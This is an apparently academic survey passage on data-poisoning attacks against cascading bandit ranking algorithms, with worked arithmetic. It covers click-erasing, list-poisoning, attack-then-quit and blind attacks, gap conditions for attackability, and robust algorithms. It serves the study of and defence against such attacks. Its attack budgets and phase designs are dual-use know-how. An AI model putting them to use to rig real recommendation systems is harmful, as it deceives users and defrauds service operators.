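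Chattopadhyay and colleagues give this as the reason UCB-based ranking algorithms resist attacks of limited duration. They tested a simple attack that clicked the highest target item in the list, or clicked nothing if there was no target, and then stopped. It did not cause linear regret with the same number of false reports as their own successful attack. This may be partly because clicks on a target high in the list prevent the learner from collecting evidence against the items below it, as in the last case above.

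If the adversary continues, the honest clicks on A and B never reach the learner. The adversary has to erase only about 78 more clicks between round 100,000 and round 1,000,000 (own arithmetic), but has to be ready at all times, because missing a few of the rare examinations could bring A back.

The adversary can also stop without losing control of the list if the learner has already recorded enough rejections. In the example, n rejections with no clicks keep A's bound below 0.2 until about round

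$$t = e^{\,n/37.5}.$$

Every 26 additional rejections double the time before the learner tries A again, and 86 multiply it by ten (own arithmetic). The false evidence can therefore last for the whole run, even though it is a tiny share of the data. However, the learner drops A as soon as other items look better, so it won't collect these extra rejections on its own. An adversary who wants to stop early must also make the targets look poor for a while, which requires more false reports. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' attack takes this approach.

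Honest clicks from before the attack offer more protection. Suppose users have already examined A 100,000 times and clicked it 50,000 times. To bring its average down to 0.2, the learner would have to record another 150,000 examinations with no clicks, so the adversary would need to erase about 75,000 clicks (own arithmetic). The attack can succeed by altering a few clicks only while the learner has little data on the rival items, which happens when the system is new or a rival has just joined the catalogue.

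A learner that uses only a sliding window of recent rounds lacks this protection, but the adversary has to erase more clicks to sustain an attack on it. With a window of 10,000 rounds, the learner has to examine A again whenever the false rejections drop out of the window. If the same limit on examinations applied within each window, the adversary would have to erase about 3,100 clicks over 100,000 rounds, eight times as many as before, and the number would grow in proportion to T (own arithmetic). Even without an attack, the learner earns fewer clicks because it has to keep re-examining items that really are poor.

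## Attacks proved against cascading bandits

Three papers prove versions of this argument for ranking algorithms, but they give the adversary very different powers. Zuo and colleagues study an adversary that sees every click and erases some. Wang and colleagues let the adversary change the lists that users see, and also study a short burst of false clicks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues study an adversary that sees none of the other users' clicks but supplies all the feedback in the opening rounds.

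### Erasing clicks while watching the feedback

A list has K places, so an adversary who promotes one item must let the learner fill the other K − 1. In the attack of Zuo and colleagues, the adversary first chooses K − 1 companion items at random and never erases a click on them. Once the learner has settled on the target and its companions, the adversary acts only when a user clicks any other item.

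Zuo and colleagues compared this attack with a baseline that has no companions and erases clicks on everything except the target. The number of clicks the baseline erased grew linearly, and it could never stop, because every list the learner might choose contained items other than the target. In one test the lists had eight places, so at least seven always held such items. The attraction probabilities came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so seven of these items shown together would get a click from about 99 per cent of users (own arithmetic).

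The baseline also failed to keep the target in the list, which is surprising because the target was the only item still getting clicks. The paper doesn't explain this. Erasing a click records a false rejection for a target further down the list, but that can't be the whole reason, because the same baseline failed in the position-based model, where erasing one click doesn't change the other items' records.

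#### Which clicks to erase

The adversary can only erase a whole click or leave it, so they can't subtract an exact amount each time as in the attack of Jun and colleagues. Zuo and colleagues' rule amounts to giving each outside item e an allowance of recorded clicks:

$$\text{allowance}(e) = n(e)\,\max\Bigl\{0,\; \min_{a}\bigl(\hat w(a) - 2\beta(a)\bigr) - \Delta_0\Bigr\}.$$

The minimum is over the target and its companions, β(a) is a confidence margin for item a, and Δ₀ is a gap that the adversary chooses. The adversary erases any new click that would take item e over its allowance.

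The number of clicks an item is allowed can fall below the number already recorded. Suppose users have examined item A 200 times and the allowed click rate is 0.10, so A is allowed 20 clicks, and it has exactly 20. The target then happens by chance to get few clicks, and the allowed rate falls to 0.09. After one more examination of A, the allowance is 18.09 clicks. The adversary can withhold only the newest click, so they can't bring the record down to 18 (own arithmetic).

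Zuo and colleagues solve this with what they call conservative estimation, in which the adversary keeps using the last allowed rate it was able to enforce. In the example, the adversary keeps using 0.10, which allows 20.1 clicks. If the user clicks A, the adversary erases the click and the record stays at 20. It switches to a newer rate only when it can meet that rate by erasing at most the current click. An induction shows that this always works. Each examination adds at most one click and never reduces the allowance at the old rate, so erasing at most the newest click is enough to keep an item within its allowance.

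The gap is limited because the allowance can't fall below zero. If Δ₀ is larger than the target's attraction probability, the adversary erases every click on the outside items and still achieves a gap only as large as that probability. The theorem treats Δ₀ as the gap the learner observes, so it seems to require Δ₀ to be below the attraction probability of every item the adversary keeps.

#### Moving the erased click

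The cascade adds a second step to the attack. After erasing a click on an outside item, the adversary reports a click on the first target or companion further down the list, or no click if there is none.

In the earlier list A, D, with attraction probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, erasing every click on A halved the recorded click rate of the target, D, to 0.1. Moving those clicks to D instead raises its rate to 0.6 (own arithmetic) and also records A as rejected, so D soon rises above A. A move changes two entries and an erasure changes one, so a move can count as twice as much manipulation. The published constant appears to include only the erasures, but total manipulation grows at the same rate either way.

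#### The theorem

For CascadeUCB1, Zuo and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds in which the target is missing from the list is at most

$$(L-K)\,\frac{12 \log T}{p^*\Delta_0^2},$$

and that for large T the attack cost is at most of order

$$\log T \sum_{e} \frac{\Delta_e + \Delta_0}{\Delta_0^2},$$

where Δₑ is the amount by which item e is more attractive than the target.

The argument in the previous section bounds the number of clicks the adversary must erase. Users examine each outside item at most about 3 log T / Δ₀² times before the learner stops recommending it. The adversary must erase Δₑ + Δ₀ clicks per examination on average to lower the item's recorded click rate from w(e) to Δ₀ below the target's.

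The bound on missing rounds is harder to prove because a learner can list an item many times without users examining it, so the proof uses regret. CascadeUCB1 loses at most about 12 log T / Δ₀ clicks to any one outside item, and each listing of that item loses at least p*Δ₀. Dividing the first figure by the second bounds the number of listings.

In the 2023 preprint, p* is the product of the attraction probabilities of the K − 1 most attractive items. This looks like a misprint for the product of their complements:

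$$p^* = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\bigl(1 - w(i)\bigr).$$

The exact loss formula of Kveton and colleagues points to this version, because a poor item at the bottom of a list loses clicks only when the user has rejected everything above it. The corresponding step in Wang and colleagues also uses complements. The difference is large when click rates are low. For lists of ten with attraction probabilities of 0.1, the printed version gives one in a billion and the version with complements gives 0.39. With probabilities of 0.5, both give 0.002 (own arithmetic). The corrected bound is weak when the other items are very attractive, because few users then reach the outside item and the learner is slow to collect evidence against it.

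The regret step is also the least secure part of the proof. It treats the altered feedback as an ordinary cascading bandit in which the outside items are worse by at least Δ₀, and it uses a regret bound that assumes fixed attraction probabilities. But moving a click makes a kept item's recorded rate depend on the items above it. The limit on examinations and the resulting attack cost don't rely on this step.

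The theorem guarantees little for runs of moderate length. Even if p* is 1, with 16 items, lists of eight, 100,000 rounds and Δ₀ = 0.1, the bound on missing rounds is about 110,000, more than the whole run (own arithmetic). The evidence that the attack works at that scale comes from experiments.

#### The tests

Zuo and colleagues attacked CascadeUCB1 for 100,000 rounds, first with 16 synthetic items and lists of eight, then with 100 MovieLens films and lists of ten. Their second baseline also gives the target random companions, but it erases every click on an item outside that group, whereas their own attack erases only some of those clicks. The two attacks kept the target in the list about equally often, but the selective attack altered about 30 per cent fewer clicks on the synthetic items and more than 50 per cent fewer on the films. The companions therefore seem to explain why the attack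 succeeds, and the selection of clicks why it needs fewer alterations.

The cost formula predicts that erasing all of A's clicks should cost less than leaving some, the opposite of the experiment's result. Suppose A has attraction 0.5 and the target 0.2. If the adversary leaves A a recorded rate of 0.1, users examine A up to 1,727 times in 100,000 rounds, and the adversary erases up to about 690 clicks. If the adversary erases every click, the gap doubles, users examine A at most 432 times, and the adversary erases at most 216 clicks (own arithmetic). The paper's test on the position-based model also found that cost falls as Δ₀ rises. The paper doesn't explain why erasing everything had the higher cost here, and the experiment used only one run length, so it is unclear whether the saving from leaving some clicks would last.

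Zuo and colleagues note that nobody had proved a lower bound on how much manipulation an attack with click feedback requires, so an attack that needs less may exist.

#### When the adversary doesn't know the algorithm

Another attack in the same paper works without knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The adversary erases each click on an outside item with a probability chosen to bring that item's click rate down to that of the weakest kept item or slightly lower. With A at 0.5 and the target at 0.2, that probability is about 60 per cent, plus an allowance for uncertainty. The theorem covers any learner that chooses poor items in at most about log T rounds. The number of erased clicks is again logarithmic in T, though with a larger constant.

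The theorem is meant to cover general click models, but it is doubtful for the cascade model because its proof treats each item's click rate separately. The attack erases clicks without moving them to another item, so in the list A, D, each erased click on A is also recorded as a false rejection of D. Erasing 60 per cent of the clicks on A lowers A's recorded rate to 0.2, but the false rejections lower D's to 0.125, so A still looks better (own arithmetic). The margins for uncertainty make up the difference early on but shrink as data accumulate.

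### Substituting items in the list

Wang and colleagues avoid false rejections by not altering the clicks. Their adversary instead adds 2K − 1 unattractive items to the catalogue. Of these, K − 1 serve as companions to the target, and the other K, which are even less attractive, serve as substitutes.

Whenever the learner lists an item that is neither the target nor a companion, the adversary shows the user a substitute. The learner attributes the user's response to the item it listed. After enough rounds, the target appears to be the most attractive item in the catalogue, followed by the companions and then all other items.

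The feedback stays natural because a real user produced it by reading a real list. A user who clicks the third item has examined and rejected the items in the first two places. The adversary therefore can't accidentally report feedback that no user could have produced, whichever click model users follow.

The proof is short because, under the attack, the learner in effect faces an ordinary ranking problem whose best list consists of the target and its companions. A learner that reliably finds the best list will find this one. The theorem covers any algorithm that shows the single best list, in the right order, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

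In the cascade model, low regret alone doesn't guarantee that the target comes first, so Wang and colleagues prove a separate theorem for CascadeUCB1, using a version that sorts its list from the highest upper confidence bound to the lowest. The expected number of rounds with the target in first place is at least

$$T - \sum_{e}\left(3 + \frac{81 \log T}{\bigl(w(\text{target}) - \tilde w(e)\bigr)^2}\right),$$

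where the sum runs over the other L + 2K − 2 items and w̃(e) is how attractive item e appears during the attack.

The constant of 81 is large, partly because this version of the algorithm has a margin about two and a half times as wide as the 2015 original's. With 50 genuine items, lists of five, a target at 0.5 and every other item appearing to be at 0.02, the theorem gives no guarantee until about 250,000 rounds (own arithmetic).

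#### The cost of hiding items

The adversary acts only when the learner lists an item other than the target and its companions, and it then changes at most K places. In each of these rounds, the learner loses some expected clicks relative to listing only the target and its companions, so the number of such rounds is at most the learner's regret divided by the smallest possible loss. Since CascadeUCB1 has logarithmic regret, the total number of changes is also logarithmic.

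But the smallest loss, which occurs when the learner lists one outside item instead of the weakest companion, can be tiny. It is proportional to the gap in attraction between that companion and the best substitute. (The preprint has "strongest" companion here, but the preceding steps give the weakest.) Both items have to be less attractive than everything in the original catalogue, so they can't differ much in attraction. If the weakest companion has attraction 0.04 and the best substitute 0.01, the earlier limit for CascadeUCB1 allows about 92,000 examinations of each outside item in a million rounds (own arithmetic).

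The tests used 50 items and lists of five, with results averaged over ten runs. With uniformly distributed attraction probabilities, the attack ranked the target first in nearly all rounds with a sublinear amount of manipulation, against CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB, BatchRank and TopRank. A test with MovieLens films gave similar results, though attacking CascadeUCB1 took more manipulation than attacking the other three. This is probably because every item except the target appears to have a very low click rate, and CascadeUCB1's margins are much too wide at such rates.

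List poisoning also gives users a worse list. Suppose the target has attraction 0.3. If the other four items have attraction 0.04 each, 41 per cent of users click something. If they are chosen at random and average 0.5, as in the attack of Zuo and colleagues, about 96 per cent do (own arithmetic). An operator would probably notice the first list quickly.

### A short attack on BatchRank and TopRank

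Wang and colleagues also propose an attack they call attack-then-quit. For a limited number of rounds, the adversary reports a click on the target whenever it is in the list and no click otherwise, then stops. The attack works on algorithms that make permanent decisions.

BatchRank, the algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues described earlier, is one of these. It starts with all items in a single group and shows each one 16 log T times, or about 184 if T is 100,000. It then splits the group if the lower confidence bounds of the best few items are all above the upper bounds of the rest.

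Under the attack, the target has 184 clicks in 184 showings and every other item has none. The target's lower bound is about 0.90, and the other items' upper bounds are about 0.10 (own arithmetic). BatchRank puts the target in its own group and ranks it first. It never compares items from different groups again, so it cannot detect that the clicks were false. By the theorem, 16 L log T rounds are enough, which is about 9,200 for 50 items (own arithmetic).

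TopRank, an algorithm published by Lattimore and colleagues in 2018, compares items in pairs. For two items i and j in the same block, it keeps a running score S that rises by one when users click only i and falls by one when they click only j, along with the number N of rounds that changed the score. It concludes that i is better than j once

$$S \ge \sqrt{2N \log\left(\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{\delta}\right)},$$

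where c is about 3.43 and δ is the error rate, usually 1/T. It then puts i in a higher block and stops comparing the two.

During the attack, each appearance of the target raises its score against every other item in its block. About 51 appearances are enough when T is 100,000. With 50 items and lists of five, the target would need about 510 rounds on average to appear that often, though the theorem requires about 3,500 to make failure very unlikely (own arithmetic). TopRank then moves the target into a block of its own at the top of the list for the rest of the run.

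Both algorithms go on to rank the remaining items from genuine clicks, so the lasting damage is confined to first place. The attack needs little manipulation, although these algorithms otherwise have an advantage over CascadeUCB1 because their guarantees don't depend on a single click model. In the experiments, it put the target first in almost every round. List poisoning took longer to reach that rate, because the learner at first put the target on top only about one time in five and needed time to distinguish it from the four companions.

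#### Why UCB learners recover

CascadeUCB1 never makes a permanent decision. Wang and colleagues tested two simple click attacks that stopped after 2,000 rounds. One erased all clicks on items other than the target, and the second reported a click on the target whenever it was listed. Neither attack kept the target in first place against CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB or PBM-UCB, a similar algorithm for the position-based model.

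Suppose a target item has received 2,000 false clicks in 2,000 examinations, its true attraction is 0.3, and a rival's is 0.5. After 5,000 honest examinations, the target's average has fallen to 0.5 and keeps falling (own arithmetic). The effect of the false clicks fades as real users respond to the item. The effect of false rejections of the rivals fades too, unless there are enough of them to last until the end of the run.

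### Attacking without seeing the feedback

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this exception. Their attack on CascadeUCB1 has three phases:

1. For C₁ rounds, the adversary clicks nothing.
2. For C₂ rounds, they click the items they want in the list, one item at a time.
3. They stop, and honest users supply all the feedback from then on.

The adversary first picks a threshold w_m, which must be below 1/K and below the attraction of every item they want in the list. The first phase lasts

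$$C_1 = L\left\lceil \frac{\alpha \log T}{K\,w_m^2} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where α is the constant in the learner's margin, 1.5 in the original algorithm.

The false ranking lasts because of the phase without clicks. All the items look equally bad, so the learner cycles through the catalogue, and each item collects far more rejections than it otherwise would. C₁ is just long enough to push every item's upper confidence bound below w_m and keep it there until round T, even as the margins slowly grow.

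In the second phase, the adversary lifts K items back above the threshold. They divide the phase into K equal parts and click a different item in each. The learner may take up to L − K + 1 rounds to list that item, and the phase is long enough to allow for this. Each item receives false clicks in only one part but may collect rejections in all K, so its average over the phase can't be much above 1/K, and the threshold has to be below 1/K.

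After that, honest clicks help maintain the false list. The K chosen items have true attraction probabilities above w_m, so clicks from real users keep these items' bounds above it. The other items have bounds below w_m, so the learner doesn't list them and users can't click them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − K/T, every later list consists of the chosen items. The number of false reports grows with log T, and the learner's regret is linear if any chosen item isn't among the best K.

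#### The film test

The film test mentioned earlier used ten MovieLens films and lists of three, with results averaged over 50 runs. The films' attraction probabilities ranged from 0.082 to 0.336. The adversary promoted the films ranked fourth, seventh and tenth, with a threshold of 0.08. Of the 11,265 false rounds, 10,260 were in the first phase and 1,005 in the second.

By the end of the first phase, each film had 3,078 recorded rejections. The second phase gave each of the three promoted films a little over 300 false clicks, just enough to raise its average above 0.08 (own arithmetic).

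| Attack on CascadeUCB1 | False reports or changes | Clicks lost in 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,233 |
| Attack-then-quit | 11,265 | 15,090 |
| Click erasing, from Zuo and colleagues | 2,927 | 145,700 |
| Blind attack, from Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 11,265 | 147,300 |

Attack-then-quit had the same budget as the blind attack but did about a tenth of the damage. Once the target films had averages near 1, the learner needed only about a dozen rejections of each non-target film to rank it below them (own arithmetic). When honest users return, they can overturn a dozen rejections much more easily than 3,078.

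Even so, the false ranking is temporary. If the service kept running past the planned 500,000 rounds, the learner would try the rejected films again after roughly three million rounds (own arithmetic), so an adversary who underestimates the length of the run will eventually lose control of the list.

Promoting unattractive items takes many rounds because the first phase grows with 1/w_m². With a threshold of 0.04 instead of 0.08, the attack would take about 42,700 rounds, or 8.5 per cent of the run (this report's calculation).

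The same sequence of false reports also worked in tests against CascadeKL-UCB and the Thompson sampling algorithm TS-Cascade, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues have no theorem for either. The first phase was probably much longer than necessary for CascadeKL-UCB. An unclicked film received 3,078 rejections, but by this report's calculation, about 250 would keep its bound below 0.08 until the end of the run.

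### What each attack demands

| Attack | What the adversary sees or knows | When they act | Proved result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click erasing, Zuo and colleagues | Every list and every click | Whole run, less and less often | Target in nearly every list of CascadeUCB1 |
| List poisoning, Wang and colleagues | Every list, and which of their own items are worst | Whole run, less and less often | Target first in nearly every list of CascadeUCB1 |
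| Attack-then-quit, Wang and colleagues | Every list during the attack | Opening rounds | Target first in nearly every list of BatchRank and TopRank |
| Blind attack, Chattopadhyay and colleagues | L, K, T and a lower bound on the attraction of the chosen items | Opening rounds | All targets in nearly every list of CascadeUCB1 |

An attacker who watches the feedback needs fewer changes. In the film test, erasing clicks took about a quarter as many changes as the blind attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the comparison unfair to the blind attack because the attacker who erases clicks has far more information. That attacker must also be able to intercept clicks in all 500,000 rounds.

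Wang and colleagues suggest that malware in a browser extension could carry out list poisoning by altering the page on the user's computer. But the proof requires a substitution every time an outside item appears, so almost every user would need the extension. If one user in ten had it, an item with an attraction of 0.5 would still appear to have an attraction of about 0.45 (own arithmetic), and the learner would keep listing it.

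The blind attack needs no access to anyone's computer, but the adversary has to supply every report until the attack ends. The published attack-then-quit theorems have the same requirement. A service with 100,000 visits a day receives 11,265 reports in under three hours (own calculation). Keeping all other users away for that long is conceivable for a small site or a new section of a larger one, but hardly for an established search engine.

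Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the false reports make up less than 3 per cent of the run, so they don't change the overall distribution of rewards much. But they all arrive together. A random list of three of the test films would get a click from about 36 per cent of users, so the first phase should have produced around 3,700 clicks, and it produced none (own arithmetic). CascadeUCB1 has no rule for flagging this, but an operator checking the daily click rate would notice it immediately.

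## Which lists an adversary can impose

The attacks described so far target particular algorithms. Balasubramanian and colleagues ask more generally which lists an adversary can impose on every low-regret learner, given a catalogue and its attraction probabilities. They call a problem attackable if the adversary can do so with little manipulation of the rewards. Their results cover combinatorial bandits, in which the learner chooses a combination of basic elements in each round, such as the items in a list or the roads in a route.

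Liu and Shroff showed that every ordinary bandit problem is attackable. But according to Balasubramanian and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Wang, Xu and Wang found linear bandit problems on which no attack of sublinear cost can succeed. It was therefore not obvious whether every ranking problem is attackable.

### Why the cost must be polynomial

An attack that treats every possible list as a separate arm can require an amount of false feedback that grows slowly with T but exponentially with the number of items. With 20 items, there are 1,860,480 possible lists of five, so a run of a million rounds would be too short for even one false report per list.

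Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore define polynomial attackability. They consider every learner whose regret is at most a polynomial in L, K and 1/p* times T to some power below 1, where p* is the smallest nonzero probability that a listed item gets examined. Against each such learner, there must be an attack that

- makes at most T^(1−γ) changes, for some constant γ above 0,
- gets a target list shown in all but at most T^(1−γ) rounds, and
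- achieves both once T exceeds some polynomial in L, K and 1/p*.

In the cascade model, this is the probability that a user rejects the K − 1 most attractive items and reaches the last position, which is the corrected p* from the theorem of Zuo and colleagues.

They call a problem polynomially unattackable if some low-regret learner shows the target lists in at most half the rounds, whatever an adversary with such a budget does. Both definitions require low regret because a learner could otherwise prevent the attack by exploring at a fixed rate, as Balasubramanian and colleagues point out.

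### The gap condition

To find out whether an adversary can impose a list, set the attraction of every item outside it to zero and compare it with its rivals. If the target list still earns more than any list with different items, the adversary can impose it. In symbols, let r(S; w) be the expected reward of list S under attraction probabilities w, and let w_S be the same probabilities with every item outside S set to zero. The gap is

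$$\text{gap}(S) = r(S; w) - \max_{S'} r(S'; w_S),$$

where the maximum is over the rival lists. A positive gap makes the problem polynomially attackable, and a negative gap makes it polynomially unattackable. The theorem leaves a gap of exactly zero undecided, because the outcome then depends on how the learner breaks ties.

A positive gap is enough for the adversary to impose the target list, for the same reason as in ordinary bandits. Once the adversary erases every click on items outside the target list, every rival list looks worse than the target by at least the gap. A learner with low regret can therefore show rival lists in at most (regret / gap) rounds.

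If the gap is negative, some rival earns more than the target even when the rival's items outside the target appear worthless, which is the worst the adversary can make them look. Inflating the target's own record doesn't work for long either, because a learner that shows the target often collects so many observations of its items that the false ones hardly matter. A thousand false reports among 100,000 observations change an average by at most 0.01 (own arithmetic). Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a standard combinatorial UCB algorithm will abandon the target when the gap is negative.

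The argument for a positive gap needs a small change in the cascade, because erasing a click on A in the list A, D also makes it look as if the user rejected D. An adversary who knows D's attraction can correct this by simulating the user's response to D. If D's attraction is 0.2, they report a click on D after one in five of these erasures and no click after the others. The learner then receives exactly the data it would get if A were worthless, and the adversary changes at most two entries per round.

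### The gap in the cascade

In the earlier four-item example, the target list contains C and D, with attraction probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and gets a click from 44 per cent of users. Any list with different items replaces at least one of C and D with an item that appears worthless. The best of these lists keeps C and gets a click from 30 per cent of users, so the gap is 0.14.

The same reasoning works for any list. The best rival gives up only the least attractive target item, so the gap is the share of users who would click that item and nothing else in the list:

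$$\text{gap}(S) = w_{\min} \prod_{\text{other items } e \in S} \bigl(1 - w(e)\bigr).$$

The gap can't be negative, since every factor is at least zero. It is zero only if the weakest item attracts nobody or one of the other items attracts everybody. The table gives examples calculated for this report.

| Attraction probabilities in the target list | Clicks on the target list | Clicks on the best rival | Gap |
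|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 and 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 and 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten items at 0.3 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.012 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also conclude, without using the formula, that the gap of any list in a cascading bandit is at least zero. Their paper describes cascading bandits as "mostly polynomially attackable", which is more accurate than "always attackable", the wording on their conference poster, because the theorem doesn't cover a gap of zero.

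A small gap doesn't necessarily make a list hard to impose on CascadeUCB1. The gap in the last row is small because nine items at 0.3 already satisfy most users, so a tenth adds few clicks. But CascadeUCB1 compares individual items rather than lists. It drops an outside item with no recorded clicks once that item's margin is below 0.3. Over 100,000 rounds, this takes at most 192 examinations of the item (own arithmetic), though these may be spread over many more rounds if few users read that far.

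The formula also covers list poisoning if w_min is replaced by w_min − u. Here the adversary replaces outside items with substitutes of attraction u, so the outside items appear to the learner to have attraction u instead of zero. The weakest companion in the attack of Wang and colleagues therefore has to be more attractive than the best substitute.

### Very weak and very strong items

Suppose an item Z that nobody ever clicks replaces D in the earlier catalogue, where A is at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.3. The adversary wants the learner to show C and Z. If the adversary erases every click on A and B, the learner cannot tell those two items from Z. CascadeUCB1 then keeps C in the list and rotates A, B and Z through second place, so Z appears only a third of the time. The adversary must keep erasing clicks on A and B, about 210,000 in a million rounds (own arithmetic).

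The adversary can break the tie by giving Z a few false clicks. If they report a click on Z in 4 per cent of its examinations, A and B drop out once their margins are below 0.04. Over a million rounds, this takes about 28,000 false clicks on Z and at most 11,700 erased clicks. Over 100 million rounds, the best rate for the false clicks is about 0.9 per cent, for a total of about 940,000 changes, or 0.9 per cent of the rounds (own arithmetic). The number of changes grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, which is much faster than logarithmic growth but still sublinear, so the adversary can promote even a worthless item.

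If Z has an attraction of 0.01, the gap is positive and the theorem applies, but the guarantee has little practical value against CascadeUCB1. In a million rounds, the learner would examine A and B about 80,000 times each, Z would be missing from about 23 per cent of the lists, and the adversary would have to erase about 72,000 clicks. CascadeKL-UCB would examine A and B at most about 2,160 times each, so the adversary would have to erase at most about 1,940 clicks (own arithmetic). The problem is attackable in both cases, but the attack on CascadeUCB1 requires erasing nearly 40 times as many clicks.

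The adversary can impose a target list even if an item outside it has an attraction of 1. The adversary has to erase a click each time a user examines that item, but the number of examinations is limited as before.

If the target list contains an item X that attracts every user, the rest of the list has no effect on the reward. Kveton and colleagues describe an extreme case where one item attracts everyone and the others attract no one. Every list containing that item is optimal, and finding one takes about L/(2K) attempts. Low regret therefore doesn't require a learner to show D rather than A alongside X.

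CascadeUCB1 still fills the second place by comparing upper confidence bounds, which the adversary can exploit by occasionally erasing the click on X when the learner shows X above A. The learner then records a rejection of both items. About 520 such erasures, spread over a million rounds, push A's bound below 0.2 and leave X's average almost unchanged (own arithmetic). Both kinds of zero gap thus seem to favour the adversary, although the published theorem doesn't settle either case.

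### The items but not their order

The list C, D and the list D, C both get a click from 44 per cent of users. The printed definition of the gap compares a target with every other ordered list, including reorderings of the same items, so taken literally it would make every gap in the cascade zero. For cascading bandits, however, Balasubramanian and colleagues take all orderings of the chosen items as the target. If the target is compared only with lists outside that set, the gaps are those in the table, and the proof works in the same way.

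An adversary who satisfies the condition can therefore choose which items appear, but the learner's sorting rule determines their order. Erasing clicks only on outside items doesn't bias the records of C and D, so the learner will usually show C above D if it puts the highest bound first, and D above C if it puts the lowest bound first.

To force D above C on a learner that sorts from best to worst, an adversary would have to keep C's recorded click rate down to 0.2. With D on top, 80 per cent of users reach C, so the adversary would have to erase about 80,000 clicks in every million rounds for as long as the attack lasts (own arithmetic). Choosing companions that are less attractive than the target requires much less manipulation. Zuo and colleagues choose companions at random, so a weak target will usually end up near the bottom of the list.

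The condition would depend on the order of the items if one user in ten gave up after each rejected item, as in the earlier example of impatience. The list C, D would then get a click from 42.6 per cent of users and D, C from 41.6 per cent, so D, C would have a gap of −0.01 (own arithmetic). If the learner could see how far each user had read, the theorem would imply that an adversary can't impose the order D, C at sublinear cost.

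### Routes that can't be imposed

In the shortest-path problem, the learner looks for the route through a network with the lowest total cost, and an adversary can't make it choose some routes. Each road has an unknown average cost between 0 and 1. The adversary can make roads outside the target route look more costly, but only up to 1. Suppose the target route has three roads that cost 0.8 each, 2.4 in total, and another route has only two roads. The adversary can't make the two-road route appear to cost more than 2, so the learner will prefer it (own arithmetic).

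Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,892 nodes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They picked 100 targets that they expected to be unattackable and 100 random ones, and ran the test ten times for each. The attack cost grew sublinearly for the random targets, and the learner kept choosing them. For the targets expected to be unattackable, the cost grew linearly and the learner almost never chose them.

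No such shortcut is available in ranking, because every list has the same number of places. A competing list is no better off using fewer items, and each outside item it includes appears worthless, so the gap is never negative. The same is true of the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight, because every solution uses the same number of connections.

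### When the adversary doesn't know the problem

The gap depends on attraction probabilities that a real adversary is unlikely to know. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that not knowing them can matter a great deal by constructing a problem with n candidate targets, each a pair of elements aⱼ and bⱼ. Only one pair has a positive gap, and the adversary doesn't know which. To find it, the adversary has to get the learner to try one pair after another.

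The difficulty comes from another option that uses all the b elements. The learner will try a given pair only if its b looks good and every other b looks poor, since otherwise it chooses the combined option. So before the learner tries the first pair, the adversary must make all the other b elements look poor. To move on to the next pair, the adversary must make its b look good again, but the learner can observe that element only through the combined option, which adds observations to the other b elements too. Each reversal must outweigh all earlier evidence, so the number of observations multiplies with every pair. If the rewards differ by steps of 0.05, each new pair takes at least ten times as many rounds as the last, and reaching the eleventh takes ten billion rounds (own arithmetic).

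Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that no general attack exists for combinatorial bandits and that attacks are difficult in practice, but they note that this doesn't apply to cascading bandits. No list in a cascading bandit has a negative gap, so the adversary doesn't have to search for a suitable target. The basic attack erases every click on items outside the chosen list, so the adversary only needs to know which items those are.

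Not knowing the items' attraction probabilities can still increase the manipulation an adversary needs, because that amount depends largely on the weakest item in the list. Suppose attraction probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the adversary picks nine other items at random to list with the target. The chance that at least one is below 0.05 is 37 per cent (own arithmetic). In a real catalogue, where most items get few clicks, the chance is probably much higher. An adversary who also wants the target ranked first needs to know which items are weaker than it. Inventing the rest of a visit requires an estimate of the target items' attraction probabilities.

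The adversary can learn these things during the attack, because they don't interfere with clicks on the chosen items and can watch those clicks accumulate. If a companion turns out to be weak, they can replace it by no longer erasing clicks on a better item. That item's next few examinations will probably bring it back into the list, for the same reason that CascadeUCB1 recovers from short attacks, so the adversary does not have to undo a growing body of false evidence.

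### The test on films

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the attack on CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB and CascadeUCB-V, the variance-aware algorithm of Vial and colleagues. They used the small MovieLens dataset of about 9,000 films and treated a rating of three stars or more as a click. They averaged the results over at least ten runs of 100,000 rounds each. Against all three algorithms, the number of times the target appeared grew linearly while the attack cost grew sublinearly, as the theorem predicts.

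The size of the catalogue is unclear. The main text describes a random sample of 5,000 films, but according to the appendix of the published version, only the top 1,000 were used because click probabilities were sparse. The difference matters for CascadeUCB1, which could examine each outside film up to 69 times before dropping it if the weakest target film had an attraction of 0.5. That allows up to 69,000 examinations with 1,000 films and 345,000 with 5,000, but the run lasted only 100,000 rounds (own arithmetic).

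The targets came from films with an average click probability above 0.1, so the experiment didn't test the weak items that are hardest to promote. With a target at 0.1, the limit for CascadeUCB1 rises to 1,727 examinations per outside film, or about 1.7 million for a catalogue of 1,000 (own arithmetic). With a limit that high, an attack could meet the definition of polynomial attackability and still be far from finished when the run ended.

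## Algorithms that tolerate corrupted clicks

When every click is genuine, a robust ranking algorithm's regret should grow at close to the logarithmic rate of CascadeUCB1. When someone falsifies clicks, the extra loss should grow in proportion to the corruption level C, so that the service loses some multiple of a hundred clicks to a hundred false reports, rather than a fixed share of all future clicks.

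A loss of order C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If an adversary makes the arms look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess between them and loses C/2 on average. They also prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data must have a loss of order C on some corrupted problems.

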